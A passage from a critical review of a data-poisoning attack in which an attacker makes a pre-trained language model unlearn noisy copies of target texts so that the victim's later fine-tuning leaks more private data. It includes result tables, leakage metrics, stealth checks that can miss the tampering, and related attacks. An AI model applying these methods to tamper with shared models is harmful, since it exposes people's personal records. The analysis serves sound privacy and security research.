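| Training, 0.1 | (0.2, 0.1, 0.1) | (0.55, 0.45, 0.1) | 0 | 0.12 |

The victim's training repairs all the damage to the member but only half the damage to the non-member. Unlearning the member has no effect on the final weights here. If the attacker unlearns only the non-member, the weights still end at (0.45, 0.55, −0.1). If the attacker unlearns only the member, they end at (0.5, 0.5, 0), as if there had been no attack.

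The toy example has no noise, since the attacker unlearns the exact texts, and no other training data. If the victim had enough other records to determine all three weights, training to a perfect fit would give the same weights from any starting point, and the attack would have no effect. A large language model has so many weights that many different settings fit the same data, so the starting weights can still matter, but training on 20,000 fine-tuning texts would probably repair some of the damage to the model's performance on non-members.

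Most importantly, the member's error is zero in every row, so the toy cannot reproduce the lower member losses in the histograms. It widens the gap only by raising the non-member's error. If real models behaved the same way, the attacker would still benefit, but the victim's model would not have memorised its training texts any more deeply.

### Does a higher starting loss explain it?

If unlearning does raise the loss on the original candidates, fine-tuning then makes larger updates on the members because of the factor 1 − *p*. The loss on the non-members falls only indirectly, as in the toy example. Wen and colleagues give this as their reason for trying to raise the loss on target texts. They argue that all the texts start with a high loss, and those in the fine-tuning data end with a much lower loss than the others. On this account, the noise in the copies would be unnecessary.

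Theory gives some support to the idea that larger gradients mean more leakage. Ye, Zhu and colleagues (2023), in *Initialization Matters*, studied networks trained with a small amount of random noise in every update. They took two datasets, *D* and *D′*, that differ in a single record, and proved that

$$\mathrm{KL} = \frac{1}{2\sigma^2}\int_0^T \mathbb{E}\,\big\lVert \nabla L(\theta_t; D) - \nabla L(\theta_t; D') \big\rVert^2 \, dt$$

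KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far apart the two resulting distributions of training runs are, and it limits how well any attack can tell which dataset the developer used. *T* is the length of training and σ² sets the amount of noise. The integral adds up the squared difference that one record makes to the gradient throughout training. If poisoning doubles that difference during the first fifth of training and has no effect afterwards, the total rises by 60%.

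The formula is only a rough guide to the attack. Ordinary fine-tuning does not add noise on purpose, and the attacker sees answers from the final model, while the formula covers every intermediate state of the weights.

There is also evidence against the explanation. Wen and colleagues found that raising the loss on the exact target texts worked well on image models but brought no comparable improvement on language models, perhaps because a language model's loss is harder to raise. Their settings differed in many ways, so this doesn't prove that the noise makes the difference, but it suggests that a higher starting loss isn't enough. It is also unclear why a higher starting loss should lead to a lower final loss, since the extra push is gone once a member's loss has fallen to where it would have been in the clean run.

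One could test this explanation by first measuring the poisoned model's loss on the original texts. If it is no higher than the clean model's, the explanation is wrong. If it is higher, one could make a second poisoned model by unlearning the exact originals until its loss on them matches the first's, then fine-tune both models for the same number of steps. They would leak about equally if the starting loss explained the leakage. If the model that unlearned noisy copies still leaked more, the noise would be contributing to the leakage.

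### Does the victim simply train for longer?

Rashid and colleagues fine-tuned for up to five passes with early stopping, which ends training when the loss on validation text no longer improves. A model that starts out worse may take longer to reach that point. If fine-tuning stops after two passes for the clean model and four for the poisoned one, the poisoned model has trained on every private text twice as many times and has probably memorised more, which would explain the lower member losses. In the formula by Ye and colleagues, training for 60% longer has the same effect as the larger gradients in the example above, provided the gradient difference stays constant, so the formula cannot distinguish between the two explanations.

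Liu and colleagues exploit this in one version of *PreCurious*, which makes the starting model worse so that the victim needs more training to reach the same performance.

The limit on ordinary loss weakens this explanation, because a model that still predicts ordinary text well should not need much extra training. But the validation texts resemble the victim's data, and the loss on those may have risen more than the loss on Wikipedia passages. In one suspicious result, Llama 2 was fully fine-tuned on Wikipedia text mixed with personal records, and the validation perplexity was 9.2 when training started from the clean model and about 11.0 when it started from the poisoned ones. Training for too long could cause that increase, but so could damage that fine-tuning never repaired. On news articles the perplexity hardly changed, yet members still became easier to identify. The image experiments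 by Liu, Papailiopoulos and Achlioptas are also evidence against longer training as a general explanation, since their networks learned the correct labels about as fast from the bad start as from a random one.

This explanation is the easiest to check, because it only requires counting training steps. Rashid and colleagues do not report how many steps each run took. Repeating the experiment with a fixed number of steps and saving the model at regular intervals would let us compare the runs after equal amounts of training. If the poisoned and clean runs leaked equally, the attack would work by delaying the point at which the victim stops training, and a victim could remove the attacker's advantage by fixing the number of passes over the data in advance.

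### Does the gain depend on the score?

The choice of score alone cannot create the effect, because the attacker unlearns noisy copies of members and non-members in the same way. If both groups come from the same source, any systematic difference between their scores must come from the victim's training. Under full fine-tuning, the gain also appears when the score is plain loss. For Llama 2 on news articles, the probability of ranking a random member above a random non-member rose from 0.79 to 0.85.

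With LoRA, however, poisoning raised that probability on the same articles only from 0.67 to 0.69 under plain loss, but from 0.75 to 0.81 under the clean-model score. With QLoRA, plain loss showed no gain. The clean-model score may simply reveal a small change that differences between individual texts would otherwise hide. That would still be a leak, because the attacker has the clean model to compare with. But with LoRA and QLoRA, anyone who queries the victim's model without a clean copy gains very little from the poisoning.

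Liu and colleagues found that this kind of comparison depends heavily on the choice of the other model. In one of their tests, comparing with an untouched model did worse than using plain loss. The best reference for their attack was the tampered starting model or one that performed slightly better. The unlearning attacker also has the tampered starting model, so the clean-model score may understate what they could do. A fuller test would score both the clean and the poisoned runs with no reference, with the clean model as the reference, and with the poisoned model as the reference, keeping the sign of the difference. This would show how much of the gain depends on using one particular score.

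### Unlearning only half the candidates

A further experiment would separate most of these explanations. The attacker unlearns noisy copies of a random half of the candidates. After the model is fine-tuned for a fixed number of steps, the experimenter compares members and non-members, each with and without unlearned copies. A second run with early stopping would show what longer training adds.

If longer training is the cause, all members should have a lower loss in the second run, whether or not the attacker unlearned copies of them. If the toy case is a good guide, members should end up with similar losses with or without copies, and non-members with copies should have a higher loss than other non-members. If Rashid and colleagues are right that unlearning a noisy copy makes the model overfit the original, members with copies should have a lower loss than members without, even after the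 same number of steps.

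## Measuring leakage, utility and stealth

All of these experiments require measuring how much a model leaks and how well it performs, and judging whether a user would notice the tampering. Each of the usual leakage measures leaves something out, and two of the most popular can make a nearly useless attack look strong.

### Cutoffs and errors

At a given cutoff for a membership score, the true positive rate (TPR) is the share of members that the attacker flags as members, and the false positive rate (FPR) is the share of non-members that the attacker flags as members. Loosening the cutoff raises both rates. Plotting TPR against FPR for every cutoff gives the ROC curve.

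AUC, the area under that curve, equals the probability of ranking a random member above a random non-member.

Best accuracy is the share of correct guesses at whichever cutoff gives the most of them. With equal numbers of members and non-members,

$$\text{accuracy} = \frac{\text{TPR} + (1 - \text{FPR})}{2}$$

so the attacker's advantage, 2 × accuracy − 1, is simply TPR − FPR. Best accuracy is slightly too generous, because finding the best cutoff requires the right answers, which a real attacker doesn't have. With 500 members and 500 non-members, even random scores reach a best accuracy of about 52% on average.

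### A high AUC with almost nobody identified

Both measures average over people the attacker can identify and people the attacker can't. For example, two hypothetical attacks might each rank 500 members and 500 non-members by how much they look like members. The broad attack ranks 25 non-members first, then all 500 members, then the other 475 non-members. The narrow attack ranks 25 members first and everyone else in random order.

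| | AUC | Best accuracy | TPR at 1% FPR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broad attack | 0.95 | 97.5% | 0% |
| Narrow attack | about 0.525 | about 54% | about 6% |

An FPR of 1% allows five mistakes. The broad attack makes all five before it identifies a single member, while the narrow attack identifies 25 members without a mistake. The broad attack still scores far higher on AUC and best accuracy, because those metrics reward sorting all the records roughly, even if the attacker can't be sure about any particular person.

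Real attacks behave like this too. In *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles*, Carlini, Chien and colleagues (2021) attacked an image classifier by treating a low loss as a sign of membership. The attack was right 60% of the time. But among the 1% of images with the lowest losses, where it should have been most certain, only 48% were members. The 1% with the highest losses were all non-members, so the attack was good at showing that an image had not been in the training data. At an FPR of 0.1%, it found no members. *ImpMIA* (2025) describes two attacks on another image classifier that both had an AUC of about 0.81, although one failed at low FPRs.

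The same thing happens in the experiments by Rashid and colleagues. When they fully fine-tuned a clean Llama 2 on news articles and used the clean-model score, the AUC was 0.81. But at 1% FPR the attack identified only eight of the 500 members, while random guessing would find five on average.

Carlini and colleagues therefore recommend reporting TPR at a low FPR, such as 0.1%, and plotting the whole ROC curve on logarithmic axes, which make the low-FPR end visible. A single point on the curve can be unstable, so *LeakBoost* (2026) also uses partial AUC, the area under only the low-FPR part of the curve.

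### How often is a flag correct?

TPR at a fixed FPR does not tell an attacker how far to trust a flag, since that also depends on how common members are among the candidates. If a share *p* of them are members, the share of flags that are correct is

$$\text{precision} = \frac{p \cdot \text{TPR}}{p \cdot \text{TPR} + (1-p) \cdot \text{FPR}}$$

Suppose an attack has a true positive rate of 20% at a false positive rate of 1%. If half the candidates are members, as in the experiments by Rashid and colleagues, 95% of its flags are correct. If an employer uses it on job applicants, and one in ten was in the clinic's addiction programme, only 69% of its flags are correct.

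*A Critical Review on the Effectiveness and Privacy Threats of Membership Inference* (Jebreel, Sánchez and Domingo-Ferrer, 2026) requires a precision of at least 95% when one candidate in ten is a member, because otherwise people flagged by an attacker can plausibly deny that their data was in the training set. No attack can meet this standard at 1% FPR, because even if it found every member, only 92% of its flags would be correct. At 0.1% FPR, an attack would need a TPR of about 17%.

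They conclude from a review of attacks on classifiers that membership inference is a weak threat under realistic conditions. But their standard seems too strict for some kinds of harm. An employer whose estimate rises from 10% to 69% may well reject the applicant without being certain.

### Counting extracted texts

For the extraction game, Rashid and colleagues report the number of successful reconstructions, or how many of 500 openings the model continued with the real ending. This metric is easy to understand and measures something an attacker would want.

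However, the count depends on how the attacker generates text. Rashid and colleagues, using the same clean Llama 2 and news articles, extracted 46 texts by always taking the most probable next token and 105 by keeping the seven most probable partial continuations at each step. A fair comparison has to use the same method for both models. The count also gives equal weight to a password and a dull sentence from a news story. It includes endings that a model could have guessed without memorising them, like some of the names in the hospital study by Szep and colleagues.

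The count also misses partial leakage. If the model's first guess at a phone number is wrong but its second is right, the attempt counts as a failure, even though an attacker could try both.

### Exposure in bits

*The Secret Sharer* (2018) introduced a measure that captures such near misses. The experimenter puts a random secret, such as a made-up number, into the training text. After training, they rank every value the secret could have had by how probable the model makes it. If *U* is the set of possible values,

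$$\text{exposure} = \log_2 |U| - \log_2(\text{rank})$$

A four-digit PIN has 10,000 possible values. If the real PIN ranks first, its exposure is 13.3 bits, the maximum. At rank 100 it is 6.6 bits, and at rank 5,000, in the middle of the list, it is 1 bit. Each extra bit halves the number of guesses the attacker needs.

*Truth Serum* (Tramèr, Shokri and colleagues, 2022) used exposure to measure the effect of adding malicious sentences to a model's training data. The median number of guesses needed to find a secret six-digit number fell from 9,018 to 230, so exposure rose from 6.8 to 12.1 bits, out of a possible 19.9. The model's single best guess would typically have been wrong in both cases. *Unmasking the Secret Code* (2026) uses exposure on fine-tuned models for the same reason, to detect slight memorisation that doesn't appear in generated text.

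A secret can have high exposure even if the model wouldn't produce it when asked. In one test in *The Secret Sharer*, the inserted sentence "The random number is 281265017" ranked first among a billion possibilities. Yet the model's most probable digit after "The random number is" was 0, so an attacker who always took the most probable next digit would have got the first digit wrong.

The values also depend on the size of *U*. At an exposure of 13 bits, a four-digit PIN is certain to be discovered, but a nine-digit number would still take over 100,000 guesses. Ordinary prose has no natural list of alternatives to rank, so exposure suits phone numbers better than discharge letters.

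Ranking billions of values takes too long, so researchers usually estimate the rank by fitting a curve to a sample. The resulting exposure estimate can exceed the true maximum, which is about 33 bits for a ten-digit phone number. Liu and colleagues therefore count a secret as reliably extracted only if its estimated exposure is above that maximum.

### Amplification and stealth

Amplification, as defined earlier, is the attacker's advantage after fine-tuning from the poisoned model minus the advantage after fine-tuning from the clean one. Liu and colleagues define stealth by the same difference before fine-tuning, which should be close to zero:

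$$\text{Adv}(\theta_{adv}) - \text{Adv}(\theta_{pre}) \approx 0$$

Until the victim trains on the private data, an attack on that data should do no better against the poisoned model than against the clean one.

In both definitions, Adv can be any measure of success, and the choice can matter a lot. When Rashid and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-Neo, a smaller model, on news articles and used the clean-model score, poisoning raised the AUC from 0.81 to 0.86 and the number of members identified at 1% FPR from two to three.

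To test for stealth, Liu and colleagues propose that a suspicious victim run three checks on the downloaded model before fine-tuning it:

1. Run a membership attack that compares the private texts with other texts from the same source. The AUC should be 0.5, since the model should not have seen either group.
2. Give the model the openings of private texts and count how often it produces the next ten tokens exactly. This should never happen.
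3. Subtract the model's perplexity on the private texts from its perplexity on validation texts. The result should be zero or less, because a positive gap would suggest that the model already knows the private texts.

Clean models don't always pass these checks. An untouched GPT-2 completed 3.6% of the texts from a set of company emails, and its perplexity gap was 6.5 on a set of financial news. The checks therefore need a trusted clean model for comparison. That limits their use, because a victim who has a clean copy of the same model could fine-tune that copy instead. They make more sense for a downloaded model that is supposed to differ from the original, such as a version adapted to medical text.

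The checks are also better suited to detecting the attack in *PreCurious* than the unlearning attack. All three flag a model that predicts the private texts too well. Unlearning noisy copies might make the model predict the originals worse, which would push the AUC below 0.5 and make the perplexity gap more negative. A victim who worries only about high values would then accept the model. The attacker also targets only 500 of the 20,000 news articles in the private data. Even if all 500 had a higher loss than every comparison text, the AUC would only fall from 0.5 to about 0.49. Rashid and colleagues do not report any of these checks.

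### What "utility" can mean

Papers on these attacks often say that poisoning preserves utility. This could mean that the released model still performs well, that the victim's fine-tuned model still performs well, or that a suspicious user would find nothing odd. Rashid and colleagues use perplexity on validation text after fine-tuning as evidence for both utility and stealth, but it measures only how well the victim's fine-tuned model performs.

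Performance after fine-tuning doesn't establish the quality of the released model, because fine-tuning may repair damage. When Wen and colleagues poisoned an image model, its ImageNet accuracy fell from 63.4% to 61.5% before fine-tuning, but only from 75.0% to 74.8% afterwards. Anyone who tested the model before fine-tuning it would have seen the larger drop. In the unlearning attack, the limit on ordinary loss is supposed to protect the released model's quality, but without knowing the limit's value, it's hard to say how well it does.

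Tampering may still be detectable when a model's perplexity is good, because perplexity is calculated from the average loss, which can hide large changes in a few texts. If perplexity rises from 16.0 to 16.3, the average loss has risen by about 0.02. If the texts are of similar length, a rise of almost 2 in the loss on just 1% of them could account for the whole increase.

A user could also look for signs other than poor predictions. Chen, Pal and colleagues (2026), in *Unlearning Isn't Invisible*, trained a simple classifier to tell from a model's outputs whether the model had undergone unlearning. The classifier was right more than 90% of the time, even with prompts unrelated to the forgotten material. Deepak, Mou and colleagues (2025), in *Identifying Unlearned Data in LLMs via Membership Inference Attacks*, identified which texts developers had made a model forget. Across 258 models,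 their accuracy was as high as 99%.

The second result is especially relevant here because the victim has the private texts and could test whether someone had unlearned them. But both studies concern unlearning for its usual purpose. The attack unlearns garbled copies and takes very small steps, so it may well leave fainter traces. Rashid and colleagues write that their poisoning can evade all detection based on the model's loss, but validation perplexity after fine-tuning is not enough to support that. Nobody seems to have tried these detectors on the poisoned models.

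### What a fair comparison needs

The clean and poisoned runs need the same scoring rule, since a better rule can find more members even if the model hasn't changed. At 0.1% FPR, Ilić and colleagues identified 14.0% of members with their score, against 1.8% for earlier methods. Using the old score on a clean model and the new one on a poisoned model would have made poisoning seem to multiply the leakage by eight. Comparing the best rule for each model is also useful, because a real attacker would choose whichever worked best.

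Members and non-members must come from the same source. *Blind Baselines Beat Membership Inference Attacks for Foundation Models* (2024) shows that in many published tests they came from different sources, and that simple methods that don't use the model could separate them better than the attacks did. Liu and colleagues avoided this problem by randomly splitting one dataset into members, non-members and the attacker's own texts.

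*Dataset Inference for Data Provenance and Privacy Auditing in Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) runs the same test on a "blind" model that never trained on the data, and counts only success above that model's as leakage. For this attack, the clean model before fine-tuning can serve as the blind model. Rashid and colleagues' plot of losses passes this check, since the two groups' losses overlapped before fine-tuning.

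One run of each kind isn't enough either, because results vary with the random choices in garbling and training. Wen and colleagues repeated each experiment with five random seeds. For one clean language model, the TPR at 1% FPR averaged 4.9%, with a standard error of 1.3 percentage points, so two runs could differ by a few points. Rashid and colleagues give no error bars, which makes a small rise, such as 5% to 7%, hard to interpret, though it matters little for a rise from 5% to 60%.

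Finally, measuring TPR at a low FPR requires many non-members. With 500 of them, an FPR of 1% means five errors, and the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 0.3% to 2.3%. An FPR of 0.1% would mean half an error, which in practice means none. The TPR is then the share of members that look more like members than any non-member does, so replacing the most misleading non-member could change the result completely.

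One of Rashid and colleagues' results for LoRA gives a TPR of 0.2% at 1% FPR and 0.3% at 0.1% FPR. No single ROC curve can produce both figures, because TPR cannot fall as FPR rises, and 0.3% of 500 members is 1.5, which is not a whole number. The result may be a misprint, but either way the figures amount to one or two texts. Carlini and colleagues used 25,000 non-members, so an FPR of 0.1% still allowed 25 false positives.

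## What the experiments on language models found

Rashid and colleagues tried the attack on two open models, Llama 2 (7 billion weights) and GPT-Neo (1.3 billion). With full fine-tuning, both leaked more private data when the victim started from poisoned weights. The increase was smaller with LoRA and QLoRA, and by some measures there was none.

### The set-up

One of the two private datasets contained 20,000 abstracts of news articles, with another 1,000 for validation. For the other, Rashid and colleagues inserted 1,000 personal records, with details such as addresses, phone numbers and passwords, into WikiText-103, a large collection of Wikipedia articles. They fully fine-tuned both models on each dataset, and also fine-tuned Llama 2 with LoRA and QLoRA. The learning rate was 2 × 10⁻⁵ for full fine-tuning and 2 × 10⁻⁴ for LoRA and QLoRA.

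The membership attacks used 500 members and 500 non-members, and the extraction attacks used 500 openings. On the second dataset, the openings came from the personal records, and the membership candidates apparently did too. The paper doesn't explain where the non-members came from. The comparison is fair if they were unused records from the same collection, but if they were a different kind of text, the attacks would look too successful on both clean and poisoned models.

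The study appeared as a preprint in August 2024, a workshop paper in December 2024 and a conference paper in April 2025. All three versions have the same main results and the same misprints. For example, each lists a best accuracy of 79.99%, which is impossible because accuracy on 1,000 candidates must be a multiple of 0.1%. The conference paper leaves out the tests of noise level and decoding method that are in the other two.

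### Identifying members

The table compares clean and poisoned models under the same score. The poisoned results are for character noise, and TPR is at 1% FPR.

| Model and fine-tuning | Private data | Score | AUC, clean | AUC, poisoned | TPR, clean | TPR, poisoned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2, full | News | Plain loss | 0.795 | 0.847 | 8.2% | 24.0% |
| Llama 2, full | News | Clean-model | 0.810 | 0.885 | 1.6% | 2.4% |
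| Llama 2, full | Personal | Plain loss | 0.779 | 0.879 | 4.8% | 16.8% |
| Llama 2, full | Personal | Clean-model | 0.848 | 0.956 | 19.2% | 56.6% |
| GPT-Neo, full | News | Plain loss | 0.745 | 0.761 | 6.0% | 9.6% |
| GPT-Neo, full | News | Clean-model | 0.807 | 0.864 | 0.4% | 0.6% |
| GPT-Neo, full | Personal | Plain loss | 0.766 | 0.783 | 4.6% | 10.6% |
| GPT-Neo, full | Personal | Clean-model | 0.906 | 0.949 | 24.2% | 51.2% |
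| Llama 2, LoRA | News | Plain loss | 0.673 | 0.693 | 5.2% | 6.4% |
| Llama 2, LoRA | News | Clean-model | 0.746 | 0.810 | 0.0% | 0.2% |
| Llama 2, LoRA | Personal | Plain loss | 0.627 | 0.633 | 3.2% | 3.2% |
| Llama 2, LoRA | Personal | Clean-model | 0.692 | 0.767 | 7.4% | 7.8% |
| Llama 2, QLoRA | News | Plain loss | 0.676 | 0.675 | 5.2% | 6.6% |
| Llama 2, QLoRA | News | Clean-model | 0.747 | 0.790 | 0.2% | 0.2% |
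| Llama 2, QLoRA | Personal | Plain loss | 0.620 | 0.623 | 2.8% | 3.6% |
| Llama 2, QLoRA | Personal | Clean-model | 0.690 | 0.757 | 6.0% | 7.0% |

Poisoning helped the attacker most when the victim fully fine-tuned Llama 2 on the dataset with personal records. With the clean-model score and five false alarms, the attacker identified 96 of the 500 members when the victim started from the clean model, 283 when the victim started from a model poisoned with character noise, and 308 when the poisoning used word noise. In most other tests, the two kinds of noise gave nearly the same results.

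On news, the same score has a high AUC but is almost useless for identifying individual members. Even with the poisoned model, it identified only 12 members at 1% FPR. Plain loss identified 120 with the poisoned model, up from 41 with the clean one. The loss of a few non-members must have changed more than that of nearly all the members. Rashid and colleagues don't examine which ones. These non-members may be abstracts made up largely of stock sentences, whose loss falls a lot once the model has trained on other articles with the same sentences.

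Some of the study's comparisons overstate the effect. The reported gain in AUC on personal data is 11 to 18 percentage points, but the 18-point figure compares the clean-model score on a poisoned model with plain loss on a clean one. When the same score is used on both models, the gain is about 11 points for the clean-model score and 10 for plain loss. Rashid and colleagues also write that their attacks beat both baselines on every metric under full fine-tuning, but on news, the clean-model score identified 2.4% of members on a poisoned model at a 1% false positive rate, while plain loss identified 8.2% on a clean one.

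The table omits the auxiliary-text score because it was never tried on a clean model. On the poisoned model, it identified about 22% to 23% of members in the news data at a 1% false positive rate, which the paper presents as an improvement of 15 to 20 points. This score ranks candidates in the same order as plain loss, so the appropriate baseline is the 8.2% that plain loss identified on the clean model, which makes the improvement 13 to 15 points. Plain loss on the poisoned model did about as well without the 500 extra texts.

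The researchers suggest that GPT-Neo leaked less than Llama 2 because smaller models memorise less, but this doesn't fit all the results. On personal data with the clean-model score, the clean GPT-Neo leaked more than the clean Llama 2 (AUC 0.906 against 0.848). The two models also differ in much more than size, so comparing them can't isolate the effect of size.

### The fine-tuning method mattered more than the poisoning

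The poisoned Llama 2 leaked less personal data when fine-tuned with LoRA than the clean Llama 2 did with full fine-tuning. The clean-model score identified 7.8% of members for the poisoned LoRA model (10.6% with word noise) and 19.2% for the clean, fully fine-tuned model. Perplexity was about 9.1 for both, so LoRA's extra protection did not make the model worse by that measure. On news, the AUC was 0.810 for both, and plain loss identified 6.4% of members with LoRA and 8.2% with full fine-tuning.

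Poisoning still raised the AUC by 0.04 to 0.08 under LoRA and QLoRA when the attack used the clean-model score. This helps the attacker roughly sort the candidates, but hardly helps to identify any of them with confidence.

These results may make LoRA look safer than it is, because the scores are weak. Ilić and colleagues have a stronger score that needs no extra training and only two passes per text, one through the fine-tuned model and one through the pre-trained model. The attacker here could run the first pass if the victim's service returned individual token probabilities, and could run the second on their own copy of the clean model.

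An attacker with a stronger score may also have less reason to poison a model that the victim will fully fine-tune. With an untampered GPT-2, Ilić and colleagues identified 83% of members, so poisoning could have added at most 17 percentage points. *SOFT* (2025), a study of how to protect fine-tuning data, reports AUCs as high as 0.9 for some attacks on untampered models after full fine-tuning, and considerable leakage after a single pass over the data. Both studies used different data from Rashid and colleagues, so nobody knows how well these attacks would have worked on Rashid and colleagues' models. Poisoning could matter more with LoRA, where the best score still misses most members, but nobody seems to have tried that combination.

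### Extracting text

The next table shows how many of 500 texts Rashid and colleagues recovered in the extraction game, depending on which invented endings the attacker had made the model unlearn.

| Model and fine-tuning | Private data | Clean model | Random endings | Model-written endings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2, full | News | 93 | 124 | 177 |
| Llama 2, full | Personal | 8 | 15 | 32 |
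| GPT-Neo, full | News | 79 | 91 | 120 |
| GPT-Neo, full | Personal | 42 | 68 | 103 |
| Llama 2, LoRA | News | 6 | 10 | 18 |
| Llama 2, LoRA | Personal | 0 | 0 | 5 |
| Llama 2, QLoRA | News | 5 | 10 | 17 |
| Llama 2, QLoRA | Personal | 0 | 0 | 0 |

As with membership inference, changing the fine-tuning method had more effect than poisoning. An attacker recovered 18 news texts from a poisoned Llama 2 that the victim fine-tuned with LoRA, but 93 from a clean Llama 2 that was fully fine-tuned.

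For Llama 2, personal records were easier than news to identify as training data but much harder to extract. A small drop in loss across a whole record can reveal that it was in the training data, but extraction fails if the model gets a single digit of a phone number wrong. It is less clear why GPT-Neo leaked three times as many personal records as the larger Llama 2.

Rashid and colleagues do not report how many endings the models could produce before fine-tuning. Some of the 93 news texts could be lucky guesses, especially if abstracts often end in stock phrases. But guessing can hardly explain the rise from 93 to 177, since the attacker prompted both models with the same openings.

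### Decoding, known text and repetition

The increase appeared with different ways of generating text. When the attacker always took the most probable next token, Rashid and colleagues recovered 46 news texts from the clean Llama 2 and 111 from the poisoned one. Even the most thorough search recovered only 105 from the clean model. With contrastive search, which discourages repetition, they recovered 32 to 42 texts from the clean model and 92 to 96 from the poisoned one.

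The size of the increase is less certain for personal data because the counts are so small. With the default search, which keeps five continuations, the attacker extracted 8 records from the clean model and 32 from the poisoned one, a fourfold rise. When the search kept three, the counts were 15 and 28, less than a twofold rise. The best result for each model was 15 for the clean one and 34 for the poisoned one.

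The attacker recovers more if they know more of each text. With the poisoned Llama 2, the count on news rose from 95 when they knew the first 10% to 326 when they knew half. On personal data it rose from 11 to 72. On news, an attacker who knew 10% of each text got about as much from the poisoned model as one who knew 20% got from the clean model. So poisoning roughly halved how much they needed to know, which makes the attack more practical for someone who has seen only the first lines of a document.

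Repetition had an even larger effect. Rashid and colleagues varied how often each target text appeared in the private data:

| Copies of each text | 1 | 3 | 5 | 10 | 15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| News texts recovered | 177 | 268 | 349 | 457 | 466 |
| Personal records recovered | 32 | 107 | 245 | 402 | 430 |

These figures are alarming for anyone whose files contain the same letter several times, but they are weak evidence of what poisoning added, because there are no matching figures for the clean model. Models memorise repeated text without any tampering, so with 15 copies the clean model might have leaked nearly as many records.

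More noise might have strengthened the membership attack. The main experiments changed only 10% of the characters, but changing 30% worked best when Rashid and colleagues compared noise levels. They do not name the model they used for that comparison. It was probably GPT-Neo on news, since their plot shows perplexities on a scale from 65 to 85 and no other combination of model and dataset came close to that range. The best setting for Llama 2 may be different.

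### Did the poisoned models stay useful?

Rashid and colleagues call the change in validation perplexity negligible for both models and all fine-tuning methods. This is right for seven of the eight combinations of model, fine-tuning method and data, where every poisoned model's perplexity ended within 4% of the clean model's, and several were slightly lower.

The exception is Llama 2 with full fine-tuning on personal data, where perplexity rose by about a fifth, from 9.15 to between 11.02 and 11.15. The typical (geometric mean) probability that the model gave to the correct token fell from about 10.9% to 9.1%. Poisoning also improved membership inference most in this setup, so the study's highest leakage figures come from a model that the poisoning noticeably damaged.

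The leak doesn't seem to require damage to the model's quality. When GPT-Neo was fully fine-tuned on the same data, perplexity barely changed, from 19.68 to 19.75, while the share of members identified rose from 24.2% to 51.2%. An attacker could therefore hope to increase leakage substantially with almost no loss of quality, though two models are too few to tell how often that would work.

A victim might not notice even a one-fifth rise in perplexity, because they would see only the final value and have no clean run to compare it with. If they also tried LoRA on the same poisoned Llama 2, they would get a perplexity of about 9.2 and might wonder why full fine-tuning did worse. They would probably blame their settings, but they might then choose LoRA, which would remove most of the attacker's gain.

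The study also measures quality only by perplexity. It does not test whether the fine-tuned models could still answer questions, follow instructions or do any of the jobs a company would fine-tune a model for.

### How much could be chance?

The study reports one figure for each configuration and mentions no repeated runs. With 500 members and 500 non-members, an AUC near 0.8 has a standard error of about 0.014 from the choice of candidates alone. Most of the gains under full fine-tuning are several times larger than that. GPT-Neo's gain on news with plain loss, from 0.745 to 0.761, is about one standard error. Some of this error should cancel out because the clean and poisoned models were tested on the same candidates, but the calculation doesn't include variation between training runs.

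The results for the auxiliary-text score give a rough idea of that variation. For each combination, Rashid and colleagues poisoned four models, using two kinds of noise, each with and without also unlearning the 500 auxiliary texts. Because that score ranks candidates by loss, all four can be compared with plain loss on the clean model. For fully fine-tuned Llama 2 on news, the four AUCs lie between 0.847 and 0.870, compared with 0.795 for the clean model. On personal data they lie between 0.879 and 0.896, compared with 0.779. Chance variation in the poisoning is very unlikely to explain the whole gain. The clean baseline is less certain, because every gain within a combination depends on the same single clean run.

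When the attacker also unlearned the auxiliary texts, the AUC rose in 14 of 16 comparisons, usually by about 0.02, a pattern the study doesn't discuss. Those texts were not in the private data, and the attacker unlearned them without adding noise. This suggests that part of the effect comes from how much the attacker unlearns, not only from unlearning noisy copies of the texts the victim will train on.

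The toy case described earlier behaves the same way. If the attacker takes one unlearning step on a third text that shares only the letter template with the other two, the non-member's squared error is 0.30 after the victim trains on the member, up from 0.25 without an attack. If real models work like this, an attacker might need only texts similar to the victim's to poison a model, which would make the attack far easier to prepare.

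Rashid and colleagues show that the whole procedure increases leakage, but not that the attacker's knowledge of the candidates contributes to the increase. One could test this directly by poisoning a model with noisy copies of unrelated news articles and measuring the leakage of the victim's articles, but they did not include this control.

### Newer models

No one seems to have published an attempt to repeat the attack on a newer model. Llama 2 and GPT-Neo are both old by now, and results on old models don't always carry over. A survey by Li and colleagues tested several attacks under the same conditions and found that some of the attacks that edit a model's weights had less effect on modern open models than on earlier ones. Success also didn't rise or fall steadily with model size. Those attacks were meant to change a model's behaviour, for example by making it obey harmful requests, so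 the results are only weak evidence about attacks on privacy.

*Loss Landscape Poisoning* (Al Mamun, Doan and colleagues, 2026) reports the closest later experiment. The attacker knows the wording of a training sentence such as "SSN number for Alice is 109387344" and wants to learn the secret number in it. The attacker writes 100 copies of the sentence with random numbers and applies gradient ascent to them, while ordinary training lowers the loss on the rest of the data, including the real sentence. In a small GPT-2 model, this raised the probability of the real number from 0.07 to 0.92.

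The researchers repeated the experiment with 100 secrets on nine language models, ranging from 82 million to 13 billion weights and including the 1-billion-weight version of Llama 3.2. With the attack, every model gave at least 99 of the secrets a probability above one half, compared with at most one without it. Average scores on six standard benchmarks changed by about two percentage points or less.

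The loss measurements support the idea that the extraction attack works by suppressing rival endings. Al Mamun and colleagues found that success depended on how low the loss on the real number was relative to the loss on the false ones, not on how high the loss on the false ones was. In successful runs, the loss on the real number was typically 1% to 6% of the average loss on the false numbers.

The three Llama models in the experiment all used LoRA, but it gave no protection, and they leaked 99 or 100 of the secrets. Rashid and colleagues, by contrast, extracted at most five of 500 personal records from Llama 2 with LoRA. The most important difference is probably that the attacker in *Loss Landscape Poisoning* takes part in the training and keeps raising the loss on the false numbers while the model learns the real one. The attacker also unlearns 100 false versions of each secret, and training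 lasts 20 passes instead of at most five. An attacker who only supplies the starting weights has to stop before the victim's training begins, so the experiment can't show whether the effect would last through that training.

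## Other ways to alter a pre-trained model so that it leaks

Researchers have made pre-trained models leak without unlearning by having them memorise the target texts in advance, training them on similar texts, altering single neurons to capture training data, and teaching them to repeat whatever they learn later. Some of these attacks recover far more data than unlearning does, and some require the attacker to know much less about the victim's data.

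### Raising the loss on images, lowering it on text

Wen and colleagues began with an attack that is unlearning in all but name. They took CLIP, an OpenAI model that matches images with text and that developers often fine-tune to classify images, and trained it to minimise

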